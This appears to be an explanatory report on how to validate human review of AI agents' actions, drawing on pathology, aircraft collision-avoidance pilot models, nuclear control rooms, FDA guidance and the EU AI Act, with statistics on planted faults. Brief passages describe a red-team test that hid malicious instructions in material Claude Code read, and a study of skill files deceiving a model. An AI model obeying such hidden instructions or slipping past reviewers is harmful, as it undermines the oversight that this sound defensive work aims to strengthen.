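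*Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) used 240 skin biopsies to study pathologists in ten US states. It concluded that diagnoses ranging from moderately abnormal moles to early invasive melanoma were "neither reproducible nor accurate" (quoted in Vogt, *Certain melanomas are often misdiagnosed*).

Sometimes a cut-off turns a small difference into a disagreement. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists estimated the percentage of cells in lung tumours that carried a certain protein. Their estimates differed by an average of 8 percentage points, but with categories divided at 1% and 50%, all three chose the same category in only 62% of 199 cases. An approval gate with a threshold has the same problem. If the threshold is 50, two reviewers who would score an action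 48 and 52 out of 100 reach opposite decisions.

Reviewers show similar disagreement when labelling content. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose whether a system should allow, warn about, review or refuse material that included images and text. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 items. However, both chose "allow" for 15,344 items, and they agreed on only 68% of the rest.

### Effects on simulation results

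Disagreement between reviewers limits how high a guard can be expected to score against one set of labels. In Turan's study, the majority view of the three personas matched the author's labels 74% of the time. A guard that reproduced the majority view perfectly would therefore appear to get about a quarter of the actions wrong. Turan notes that the stronger guard model's small advantage may also be no larger than the disagreement over labels.

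When two people choose between two labels and agree on a share *a* of cases, a judge can match at most (1 + *a*)/2 of their individual labels, because on every disputed case it matches one person and contradicts the other. The annotators in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* agreed 80% of the time, so the maximum there is 90%. The study's automated judge matched 78.1% of labels. It matched 85.2% on the runs where the annotators agreed, but that score leaves out the disputed runs, which may be the ones where oversight matters most.

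Changing the labels can also change the measured performance of a design. A gate that escalated all 125 of Turan's actions would produce 45 false alarms under the cautious persona's labels and 87 under the pragmatic persona's. The choice of automated judge can have an even larger effect. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), three language models judged whether harmful instruction files had deceived a Qwen model. On the same transcripts, the measured rate of deception was 22.4% with one judge, 72.3% with another and 94.8% with the third. Agreement between the judges was no better than chance (kappa = −0.06).

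A simulation that spreads human errors evenly over cases and wrong answers, as FALCON's does, also fails to reproduce how real disagreements cluster on particular cases. All eight melanoma experts agreed in about 53.5% of cases, the rate expected if each had independently matched the official answer 92.5% of the time. But under that assumption, only one or two of the 792 cases would have lacked a majority, and 72 did. Most of the undecided invasive melanomas were very thin, with no majority on 34 of the 103 thinnest and 3 of the 96 thicker ones.

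Zhang and colleagues could have made their simulated expert more realistic with data they already had. Three pathologists had labelled each colon tissue image in the original training set, and eight annotators had labelled all the collagen images. The team used majority votes as the correct answers. If the simulated expert had given one of the individual labels recorded for each image, its errors would have been on the images that people find confusing.

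Evenly spread errors also exaggerate the benefit of a second reviewer. If two equally skilled reviewers decide independently on each case, but some cases are harder than others, then

**share that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across cases**

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious dangers and 10% of subtle ones, and half of all dangers are subtle. One reviewer catches 50% of all dangers. A simulation with a constant 50% catch rate predicts that two reviewers will catch 75%, but they would catch 59%.

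The gap is sometimes smaller. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who fixed each silent defect ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12. If every defect had the average fix rate, two independent reviewers would fix about 63% of the defects. With the separate rates, they would fix 59%. The difference matters most for the hardest defect, where a second reviewer would raise the chance of a fix only from 8% to 16%.

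*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* examined what happens when every skin biopsy gets a second opinion. The rate of wrong diagnoses fell only from 47.9% to 44.8%. Diagnoses that were too serious fell by half, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but those that were not serious enough stayed at about 42%.

Extra opinions help most with mistakes that few people make. Suppose three readers vote and each makes the same mistake with probability *p*. The vote is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is about 3% when *p* is 10% but 84% when *p* is 75%. Single readings of moderately abnormal moles were wrong 75.3% of the time, so a vote would probably make those diagnoses worse. Errors in breast biopsies were less common, and second opinions helped more. Cutler and Kolter summarise a 2016 simulation study in which second opinions reduced wrong diagnoses from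 24.7% to 18%.

An error rate of 75% also raises doubts about the reference diagnosis. Most pathologists may be making the same mistake, or the reference panel may be using an unusual threshold for the diagnosis. More readings of the same slides can't show which explanation is right.

### Learning from disagreement

Disagreement can also show an organisation where its rules are unclear, and discussing disputed cases can lead to better decisions.

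Clear rules seem to help reviewers agree. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators working from written safety criteria for each case agreed on 210 of 216 agent runs (97.2%), compared with 80% in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, although the runs were different. Pathologists have used disputed cases to examine their criteria. For *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish experts read ten breast biopsies that local groups had failed to agree on, then discussed them in two online meetings.

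A second opinion can also change a patient's treatment. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, specialists re-examined 121 skin lesions and disagreed with the original diagnosis in 68 cases, changing five from benign mole to melanoma. The researchers assumed the specialists were right, but even if only one of those five changes was correct, it could save a life.

One of the hospitals in the German study requires two people to confirm every melanoma. In Haggenmüller and colleagues' comparison of six hospitals, its diagnoses differed from the expert panel's in 5.7% of cases, while the rates at the other five ranged from 17.5% to 19.3%. The hospital also uses special microscopy and staining more than the others, so the second person may not explain the whole difference.

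Reviewers can agree on a rule that is wrong. If a company's policy calls every deployment to a staging server safe, its reviewers may all agree until an agent deploys to one that contains real customer data. The original labels are therefore worth keeping after a discussion, as in *AURA-Eval*, which recorded its final labels separately. Researchers can then test an oversight design against each reviewer's labels and see whether it still beats the alternatives.

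A simulation could also include the discussion between reviewers. In the example of 100 actions, A and B would need to discuss only the 10 on which they differ, and might stop all 15 that either had flagged. The organisation would pay for 200 reviews to find those 10 disagreements, and the reviewers would never discuss a danger among the 85 actions that both had passed.

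## How other fields check simulated human performance

Aviation, road safety and nuclear power relied on simulations of people long before anyone simulated a reviewer of AI agents. Engineers in these fields couldn't cause real accidents to see how people would respond, but they could compare parts of their simulations with real behaviour. The closest parallel to a reviewer model is the simulated pilot that engineers use to test collision alarms. Decades of flight records show where the assumptions about that pilot were wrong and how much the errors mattered.

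### Driving simulators

A driving simulator puts a real driver on an artificial road, whereas a reviewer model replaces the person. In both cases, researchers have to show that the artificial part doesn't distort the result. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers 44 studies that directly compared simulated with real driving. In about half of them, the simulator reproduced either the measurements from the road (absolute validity) or at least their pattern (relative validity). A third of the studies produced non-valid results.

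These proportions cover only the simulators that someone chose to check, and may not hold for the rest. Wynne and colleagues point out that researchers often use driving simulators, although there is little evidence that these simulators are valid.

They also found no straightforward relationship between how realistic a simulator was and how valid its results were. The language-model customers described earlier showed something similar, so even an exact copy of an approval screen doesn't remove the need to check the catch rate.

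A simulator validated for one purpose also needs a new check before researchers use it for another. For example, people may steer realistically in a simulator but, when the simulated car steers itself, pay less attention than they would on the road. *Validation of a driving simulator for research into human factors issues* (Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues, 2019) used on-road and simulated driving to evaluate a Monash University simulator specifically for research on automated vehicles.

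### The standard pilot

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last protection against a mid-air collision if air traffic control and other safeguards fail. It tracks nearby aircraft. When a collision seems possible within about half a minute, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. The pilots then have to carry out the instruction.

Dangerous encounters are too rare in normal flights to test the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS, so engineers generate them from statistical models of air traffic. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) reports that one such model drew on 5.8 million encounters recorded by 180 American radars. The simulated pilots usually follow a standard set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. They wait 5 seconds after the first advisory,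 then accelerate up or down at 0.25 g. They respond to any later advisory after 2.5 seconds.

The main result is a risk ratio:

**risk ratio = P(near collision with TCAS) / P(near collision without TCAS)**

In a near collision, aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated 500,000 encounters and found that when both pilots responded, TCAS version 7.1 had a risk ratio of 1.59%, compared with 1.61% for version 7.0, meaning that TCAS prevented more than 98% of near collisions.

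However, the same pilot model is also built into TCAS. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS chooses between climbing and descending by projecting both manoeuvres, each with a five-second delay and a constant acceleration. A simulation with the standard pilot model can therefore find faults in the alarm's logic, but it can't show what happens when real pilots don't respond as that logic assumes.

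Pilots sometimes flew the wrong way after hearing "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", a problem that version 7.1 corrected. Simulations with the standard pilot could not have revealed it, because the standard pilot always flies in the right direction. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated version 7.1 in more than eight million simulated encounters, including some in which one pilot, unlike the standard pilot, ignored the advisory.

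### What pilots did in recorded flights

Estimates of how often pilots follow advisories differ widely. *Final report on the safety of ACAS II* (Raynaud and Arino, 2006) found a response rate of about 90% in onboard recordings from four European airlines, with reactions generally close to the standard. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) found a rate of 56% in American radar recordings. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski) classified 38% of advisories in European radar data as followed.

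| Evidence | Test of the pilot's response | Not followed or flown the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard recordings, four European airlines | Response to the advisory | About 10% |
| Survey of 3,800 pilots | Pilots' own reports | About 11% |
| US radar, 80,955 climb or descend advisories | At least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 44% |
| European radar, strict method | Vertical rate 8 seconds after the advisory | 58% |
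| European radar, adjusted method | The same, with allowance for reaction time and acceleration | 10% |

The last two rows come from nearly the same advisories but differ in how compliance was scored, as *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) explains. An aircraft flying level and told to descend at 1,500 feet per minute needs 3.1 seconds to reach that rate at 0.25 g. With the 5-second delay, even the standard pilot would just miss an 8-second deadline. If the aircraft had been climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, it would still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute after 8 seconds.

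Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a method that gives pilots credit for a response in progress. Stroeve reports that, under this method, pilots ignored the advisory or flew the wrong way in 10% of first advisories, and responded too weakly in another 31%. For climb and descend advisories, they ignored the advisory or flew the wrong way in 27% of cases. Anyone who calculates a reviewer's catch rate from an agent's logs has to make similar choices, such as whether a developer who approves a dangerous command and interrupts it two seconds later has caught the danger.

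The American figure has the opposite problem in some cases. On approaches to parallel runways, one common group of descend advisories had a response rate of 99.98%, but these aircraft were already descending at 500 feet per minute or more and would have passed the test even if the pilots did nothing. When similar aircraft received an advisory to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing, the rate was 4.4%.

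Ignoring an advisory isn't always a mistake, just as overriding a drug warning isn't. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. American rules also let pilots disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they can keep clear of it. But a failure to follow an advisory contributed to a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002.

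### How the gap changed the safety estimates

The obvious correction is to replace the perfect pilot with one who responds at the average recorded rate. Londner and Moss tested whether this is enough by running almost four million simulated encounters with different pilot models. In one model, every pilot had a 66% chance of responding. In another, the chance still averaged 66% but varied with features of the encounter, such as the type of advisory and whether it reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent.

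The risk ratio was 21% higher with the second model when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did. The average response was the same, but the simulated pilots responded less often in encounters where responding would have helped most.

For a single responder, let *r* be the probability of a response in an encounter and *b* the amount by which a response would reduce the probability of a near collision. The average reduction is

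**mean(r·b) = mean(r) · mean(b) + cov(r, b)**

where cov is the covariance, which is negative if *r* tends to be low when *b* is high. A simulation that uses only the average response leaves out this last term.

The same mistake could be much larger in an approval gate. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous commands, of which 90 would each do damage that takes an hour to repair and 10 would each do damage that takes 100 hours. A reviewer catches 80% of the minor commands but only 20% of the serious ones, because the serious ones look routine. The average catch rate is 74%, so a simulation that applies it to every command predicts that the reviewer will prevent 74% of the damage, when the reviewer actually prevents 25%. If reviewers instead take more care when the stakes are high, as many developers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they do, the average would make the design look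 worse than it is.

The 21% figure is less certain than the principle behind it. The radar recordings contained few encounters that would have ended in a near collision without TCAS, so Londner and Moss had to apply response rates from mostly harmless encounters to dangerous ones. In the simulated encounters where a response mattered most, the aircraft typically flew straight at each other. The corresponding recordings included aircraft on parallel paths, whose pilots could probably see each other and safely ignore the advisory, so real pilots might respond more often in head-on encounters than the model predicts. A reviewer model based on approval logs would have the same weakness, since most logged commands are harmless.

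### When the pilot model changes the ranking

An inaccurate pilot model would matter less if simulations using it still showed which alarm was better. Stroeve tested this by comparing TCAS, which uses rules written by experts, with its intended successor, ACAS Xa, whose decisions a computer optimised using models of aircraft and pilots. The table shows the results for encounters that involved both turns and changes in climb or descent. Without an alarm, all of them would have ended in a near collision.

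| Simulated pilots | Near collisions per 1,000 with TCAS | With ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the standard | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Both always respond, but timing and acceleration vary | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Each has a 90% chance of responding at first and may reconsider | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Each has a 90% chance of responding at first and never reconsiders | 19.5 | 21.1 |
| One follows the standard, the other never responds | 33.3 | 39.8 |

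ACAS Xa was better only with the standard pilots. When just the pilots' timing and acceleration varied, it did slightly worse than the other system. Stroeve suggests that the optimisation may have made ACAS Xa less robust to variations it didn't fully include. An escalation rule that learns from a simulated reviewer, as FALCON does, could have a similar problem.

The reversal doesn't show that TCAS is the better system. In encounters with only turns or only changes in climb or descent, ACAS Xa did at least as well as TCAS with every pilot model. Stroeve used artificial encounters and a development version of ACAS Xa, and drew no final conclusion about which system is better. A European validation study that he cites used more realistic encounters and found a safety benefit for ACAS Xa of 16% to 24% when pilots followed the advisories, and 47% when one pilot didn't.

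The rate of near collisions also depends on what pilots do after ignoring the first advisory. Two pilot models had the same 90% chance of an initial response, but in one, pilots who ignored the first advisory never reconsidered, and in the other they might. When both aircraft flew straight, there were 11.1 near collisions per 1,000 encounters with TCAS under the first model and 1.2 under the second. The equivalent for an approval gate would be whether a developer who has approved one suspicious command looks harder at the next.

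Validation studies have often left out another possibility, that neither pilot responds. They use the formula

**P = R · P(both respond) + (1 − R) · P(only one responds)**

where *R* is the response probability and each *P* on the right is the chance of a near collision in that case. With *R* = 0.9, Stroeve's figures for straight flight give about 0.5 near collisions per 1,000. His simulation of pilots who never reconsider gave 11.1, mainly because both pilots ignored the advisory in about 1% of encounters. Even this assumes that the pilots decide independently. Anything that leads both to ignore an advisory, such as clear weather in which each thinks the other is easy to avoid, would make this case more common.

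### What happened after the simulations

Katz and colleagues report that jet traffic rose eightfold between 1970 and 2025, while the risk of a mid-air collision involving passenger jets and similar aircraft fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one collision every 650 million flight hours. TCAS came into wide use in the mid-1990s, and experts consider it an important contributor to the later improvement. The record supports the claim that TCAS makes flying safer, but it can't confirm a risk ratio of 1.59% because air traffic control and training also improved.

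Aviation researchers also repeated their analysis when conditions changed. In 2002, Europe reduced the standard vertical separation between high-flying aircraft from 2,000 to 1,000 feet. Earlier studies had predicted how TCAS would perform under the new rule, and Raynaud and Arino later replaced those studies' assumptions with recorded traffic, pilot responses and altimeter errors. An organisation that simulated an approval gate could likewise replace its assumptions with recorded data once the gate had been in use for a few months.

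Another solution is to rely less on the pilot by linking TCAS to the autopilot, which then carries out advisories automatically. SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, assessed such a link, and Airbus already offers one on some aircraft. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that automation increased the share of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with one type of climb advisory. Training also helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

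### Crews in nuclear control rooms

A nuclear control room can fail even if its alarms, displays and procedures each work on their own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore includes validation of the complete system in its reviews of new designs, which follow the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out a method and criteria for this step. Operating crews work through realistic scenarios in a control room simulator, so the test includes how the people, equipment and procedures affect one another.

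For an approval gate, this means testing the escalation rule, screen, workload and reviewers together. Testing them separately would have missed the leniency Yan found in reviewers who had written their own rules.

Nuclear safety analysts also predict how likely a crew is to make a particular mistake, using methods known as human reliability analysis (HRA). An international study tested these methods by comparing analysts' predictions with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a simulator at the Halden research centre in Norway. The teams of analysts made their predictions without knowing how the crews had performed. The NRC published the study's final report. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) then reported a similar comparison on the simulator of an American plant.

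*Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* notes that the international study, unlike earlier benchmarks, emphasised comparing methods with data instead of with one another. This matters because two methods can agree and both be wrong. Several language models playing the reviewer could likewise give similar catch rates because they share a weakness. The paper also stresses comparing both the analysts' numbers and their explanations with what happened. A simulation that predicts the right catch rate for the wrong reason would probably fail on a new screen.

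Fourteen crews are enough to expose a bad prediction about a difficult task, but not to confirm a very low error rate. If all 14 crews completed a task without error, the true error rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without an error. Crews in a simulator also probably expect something to go wrong, so analysts still have to judge how well their behavior there carries over to a quiet night shift.

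### Medical devices and the cost of a wrong decision

Makers of medical devices use computer models to predict, for example, whether an implant will break. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide how much to rely on these predictions. Its *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends basing that decision on risk. It builds on V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

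The manufacturer first states the question and how the model will help answer it. The risk of relying on the model depends on how much the model influences the decision, given the other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The greater the risk, the stronger the evidence for the model needs to be.

A simulated approval gate could therefore be good enough for one purpose and not another. If a team used it only to shortlist screens for a test with people, that test would probably expose a bad design. But if the simulation were the team's only evidence for letting an agent change patients' records, an error in the reviewer model could lead directly to harm.

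The FDA's framework for assessing the credibility of simulations in medical device submissions covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. It therefore can't certify a language model as a stand-in for a human reviewer. Engineers can check a model of a metal implant against the laws of mechanics, but no comparable laws describe how a tired developer reads a command.

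To check how people will use a medical device, manufacturers run usability tests in which representative users, such as nurses or patients, perform the most safety-critical tasks under realistic conditions. These tests are better at finding design faults than at measuring how often those faults cause errors. Seeing why a nurse presses the wrong button can be enough to justify moving it, but a small test can easily miss rare mistakes. With 15 users, a mistake that one person in ten makes has a 79% chance of appearing at least once, while a mistake that one in a hundred makes has a 14% chance.

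### Applying these methods to AI agents

A team with a simulated approval gate could borrow from all of these fields. It would first state the simulation's purpose, such as ranking three escalation rules for routine coding work. Before testing people, it would write down the catch rate it expects for each rule and type of danger. If the predictions held for file deletions but failed for requests to send data outside the company, the team could use the simulation for deletions but would need evidence from tests with people for the rest.

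The result might not stay valid for long. TCAS has been in wide use for about 30 years, and even small changes to it need extensive analysis before approval. But Katz and colleagues explain that growing air traffic has made some of its original assumptions outdated and increased the number of unnecessary alerts. Coding agents change much faster, as the switch in Claude Code's default mode showed.

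The range of situations is also much harder to define for an agent. Engineers can describe an encounter between two aircraft with a fairly short list of quantities, including distance, speed, direction and rate of climb, and then sample millions of combinations. No such list covers everything a coding agent might do, because a normally harmless command can be dangerous because of what a file contains or what the agent did an hour earlier. A simulation with a million commands may still leave out an important kind of situation.

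Pilots also differ from developers. Airline pilots have trained for advisories and generally have to follow them, and in the busiest European airspace an advisory occurs only about once every 7,259 flight hours. A developer may see dozens of approval prompts in a day, often has no training in reviewing them, and has to decide whether the agent is right. Pilot data therefore can't show how often developers catch an agent's mistakes or how quickly they get used to prompts.

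Developers of agents can plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in ordinary work, as airports do with fake weapons, and repeat the test after each major update. Aviation engineers lack this advantage because they can't stage near collisions on passenger flights.

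## What evidence to require before high-stakes use

European law lists what the reviewer of a high-risk AI system must be able to do, and American medical regulators want to know how people perform when they use a device. Neither sets the share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation that wants to rely on human review where errors are serious has to choose its own target and plan its own tests.

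### What current rules demand

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, and those in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A coding agent on a developer's own computer would normally fall outside both groups.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. But a provider could supply a clear screen, a warning about over-reliance and a working stop button, and the reviewers might still approve almost everything. Article 14 sets no required level of accuracy. Its only number applies to systems that identify people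 from biometric data, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The European Commission's *Article 9* comes closer to requiring a measurement. Providers must test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, and the tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's other requirements, including human oversight. A regulator could reasonably ask for a catch rate on that basis. However, the thresholds apply to the AI system, and the provider chooses them. Tests on real work are optional, so a provider could try to satisfy Article 9 with simulations alone.

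These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. This was partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. A later standard could still specify how to test reviewers.

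Article 60 lets companies test a high-risk system on real work before selling it. It should have applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement did not affect its chapter. The conditions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* include a test plan approved by the authorities, informed consent from participants and qualified overseers. A test can last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why. After a serious incident, the company must reduce the danger at once or stop the test. It must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so it can't test reviewers on real actions that nobody could undo.

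The FDA pays more attention to how people and software perform together. *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), a set of principles from the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts, recommends that developers focus on the human-AI team and not only on the model. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, FDA guidance describes studies in which doctors read images with and without the software. These studies measure how much disease the doctors detect, which is close to a catch rate. But each study covers one product and one task, and the FDA has not used them to set a general threshold for human oversight.

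### Five stages of evidence

Medical researchers usually test a new tool in stages and give it more influence over patients as the evidence accumulates. An oversight design could go through similar stages.

| Stage | Who reviews | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and simulation | Several rival reviewer models | The rule works as specified, and a stated catch rate would be enough |
| Experiment | People like the eventual reviewers, on prepared cases | One design beats another in a first session |
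| Silent trial | Staff working as before | The rule would escalate most real dangers without too many false alarms |
| Limited live use with planted faults | Staff using the new design | The catch rate is above a stated level in these conditions |
| Continued measurement | The same staff and their successors | The catch rate stays above that level |

The first stage requires few resources and may be most useful for rejecting designs. If a design would meet its target only with reviewers who catch 99% of dangers, the team can drop it before recruiting anyone. A break-even figure like READY's is better for this purpose than a single assumed catch rate.

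The experiment should use the same kind of reviewers as the real deployment. If nurses will supervise the agent while caring for patients, software developers are poor substitutes, and nurses with no other duties during the test are only slightly better. The team should also match the expected workload and make dangerous cases as rare as is practical.

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but its output doesn't affect them. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage. The model made predictions for new patients, but their doctors couldn't see them. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial. The researchers found that, among other things, the patients' ages and the image format had changed. After they dealt with these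 problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

An approval gate could have a similar trial. Developers would continue to approve commands as usual while the new rule recorded which ones it would have escalated. Experts would then examine a random sample of commands, including some the rule would have let through. This would estimate the share of dangerous actions the rule would escalate and the number of false alarms it would raise on real work. Because nobody would respond to the new escalations, the trial couldn't measure the catch rate or show what the agent would do after a refusal.

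The fourth stage puts the design into use with a few teams, ideally on reversible work. Medicine has a reporting guideline for this stage, DECIDE-AI (2022), which covers small, early evaluations of AI decision support in live care. It asks researchers to describe the users and their training, how often users departed from the system's advice, what errors occurred and whether the system changed during the study. These details would also be useful in reports on approval gates, which often describe the reviewer with only a single number.

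Planted faults raise ethical problems. A fake dangerous command must be unable to run, as in Anthropic's experiment, where only the text of the prompt changed. In a hospital, a false entry in a patient's record could mislead another doctor, so the fault should appear only on the reviewer's screen and disappear as soon as the reviewer decides. The organisation should tell reviewers that it plants faults, but not when. Reviewers may count as participants under Article 60, in which case they would have to consent.

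Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, because an employer could reuse the results in performance reviews. They suggest that employers could respond to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. Avoiding punishment also improves the measurement, because reviewers who fear it have a reason to reject anything doubtful, which raises the catch rate but also blocks safe work.

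### Promotion and withdrawal

Some proposals tie an agent's authority to the evidence. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes that a medical system should start by only raising alerts. With good results, it could recommend actions for a person to review, and later carry out a few narrowly defined ones itself. The researchers have not tested this framework in a trial, and it does not specify how much evidence each step needs.

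*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives a more exact rule. An agent earns authority separately for each skill, starting with observation and ending with independent work. The main evidence is the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. Promotion requires a person's authorisation and a correction rate that is below a ceiling and lower than it was three measurement periods earlier. If a validated quality score is available, the agent must pass that too. The agent is demoted automatically if the correction rate gets too high.

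The trouble is that the correction rate, like a count of recorded incidents, also falls when reviewers stop noticing mistakes:

**correction rate = error rate × catch rate**

If an agent makes mistakes in 10% of its outputs and reviewers never "correct" outputs that were right, a drop in the share of mistakes they catch from 80% to 20% lowers the correction rate from 8% to 2%. With a 5% ceiling on the correction rate, the agent now qualifies for promotion on this measure because its reviewers are catching fewer mistakes. The automatic demotion would fail for the same reason.

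Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and recommend periodic checks with planted mistakes, which make it possible to correct the figure. If reviewers catch 20% of the planted mistakes, a correction rate of 2% implies an error rate of about 10%, provided the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones. The paper's pilot doesn't test this part of the proposal. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and had a language model score the answers.

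An organisation should decide in advance what would make it withdraw a design. For example, it could plant faults in batches of 50 and suspend the design if reviewers missed six or more in a batch. If the true catch rate stayed at 95%, about 4% of batches would trigger an unnecessary suspension. If the rate fell to 80%, each batch would have a 95% chance of triggering a suspension; if it fell only to 90%, the chance would be 38%.

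This rule depends on the level of performance as well as sudden changes, so it avoids the fault that made TRAP miss slow declines. Other grounds for withdrawal could be a serious incident, a much heavier workload than the organisation tested, or a sharp rise in false alarms. After a withdrawal, the agent would do only what the earlier evidence supports, such as preparing changes for a person to carry out.

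### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose that reviewers catch every one of *n* planted faults. If their true catch rate were only *c*, and the trials were independent, the probability of this result would be *cⁿ*. To conclude with 95% confidence that the catch rate is above *c*, the team needs

**cⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c)**

For a catch rate of 90%, *n* is 29, because 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. For 99%, *n* is 299. If reviewers miss some of the faults, the team needs to test them on more faults.

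| Catch rate to show | With no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team has to choose a row and column before starting. If it starts with 29 cases and adds more each time somebody misses one, it gets several chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Reviewers who catch all of 100 planted faults could therefore still be missing up to about 3% of such faults.

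Even a good reviewer will probably fail a test with 29 planted faults, because someone who catches 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. To give such reviewers about an 80% chance of showing that they catch more than 90%, the team would need around 180 planted faults and could allow 11 misses. A small test is therefore practical only if the reviewers are far better than the 90% target.

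If one request in 200 is a planted fault, 299 faults require 59,800 requests. Twenty reviewers who each handle 50 requests a day would need about 60 working days. This delay can do harm, because a company that spends three months testing a better design leaves its developers with the old one. It could instead introduce the new design in half of its teams, chosen at random, and plant faults in both halves. Some teams would benefit immediately, and the company would get a fair comparison.

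Simulated runs don't count toward *n* because they don't test the people who will do the job. A computer can simulate 299 planted faults in a fraction of a second, but whether the simulated reviewer catches them depends on the catch rate, formula or language model that the researcher supplied. More runs only give a more precise estimate of how that simulated reviewer performs.

Repeated trials on one person can also mislead, because reviewers differ. Suppose four reviewers in five catch every fault and the fifth catches half, for an average of 90%. If the team picks one reviewer at random and plants 299 faults, that reviewer has an 80% chance of catching them all. The team would then wrongly conclude that its staff catch more than 99% of faults. The trials also influence one another, because a reviewer who has just caught a planted fault may look harder for the next.

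The number of reviewers therefore matters as well as the number of faults. If the team tests 29 randomly chosen reviewers and finds none careless, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of all its reviewers are careless. To tell whether a reviewer is careless, the team would need to test them with several faults, because someone who catches only half of all faults still has a 50% chance of catching the first.

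Tests of software have the same weakness. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks on Claude Code in auto mode, ten times each. The attacks hid malicious instructions in material the agent read, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. But an attack that fails once will probably fail again. In the worst case, where all ten attempts at an attack always give the same result, there are only 72 independent trials and the bound is about 4%. Anthropic could lower the bound much more by adding new attacks than by repeating the old ones.

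### Rare disasters and changing agents

Some disasters are too rare to measure directly. To show that an agent destroys a production database in fewer than one in a million actions, a company would need to observe about three million actions without such a loss, and the loss could happen while it gathers that evidence.

A company can reduce the number by measuring the steps separately. Suppose it checks 300,000 actions and finds no attempt to delete a production database, so attempts occur in at most one action in 100,000. It then tests the escalation rule and the reviewers with planted deletions, and can establish with as few as 29 that together they stop at least 90% of attempts. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one successful deletion in a million actions. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the combined bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

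The calculation holds only if real attempts are no harder to recognise than planted ones. It also covers only the kinds of disaster that somebody thought to plant. Trials with fake deletions, however many, would not reveal that an agent could leak the data instead. For the gravest errors, it makes more sense to prevent or limit the damage in ways that don't depend on a reviewer, such as keeping backups that the agent can't reach or withholding the password for the production database.

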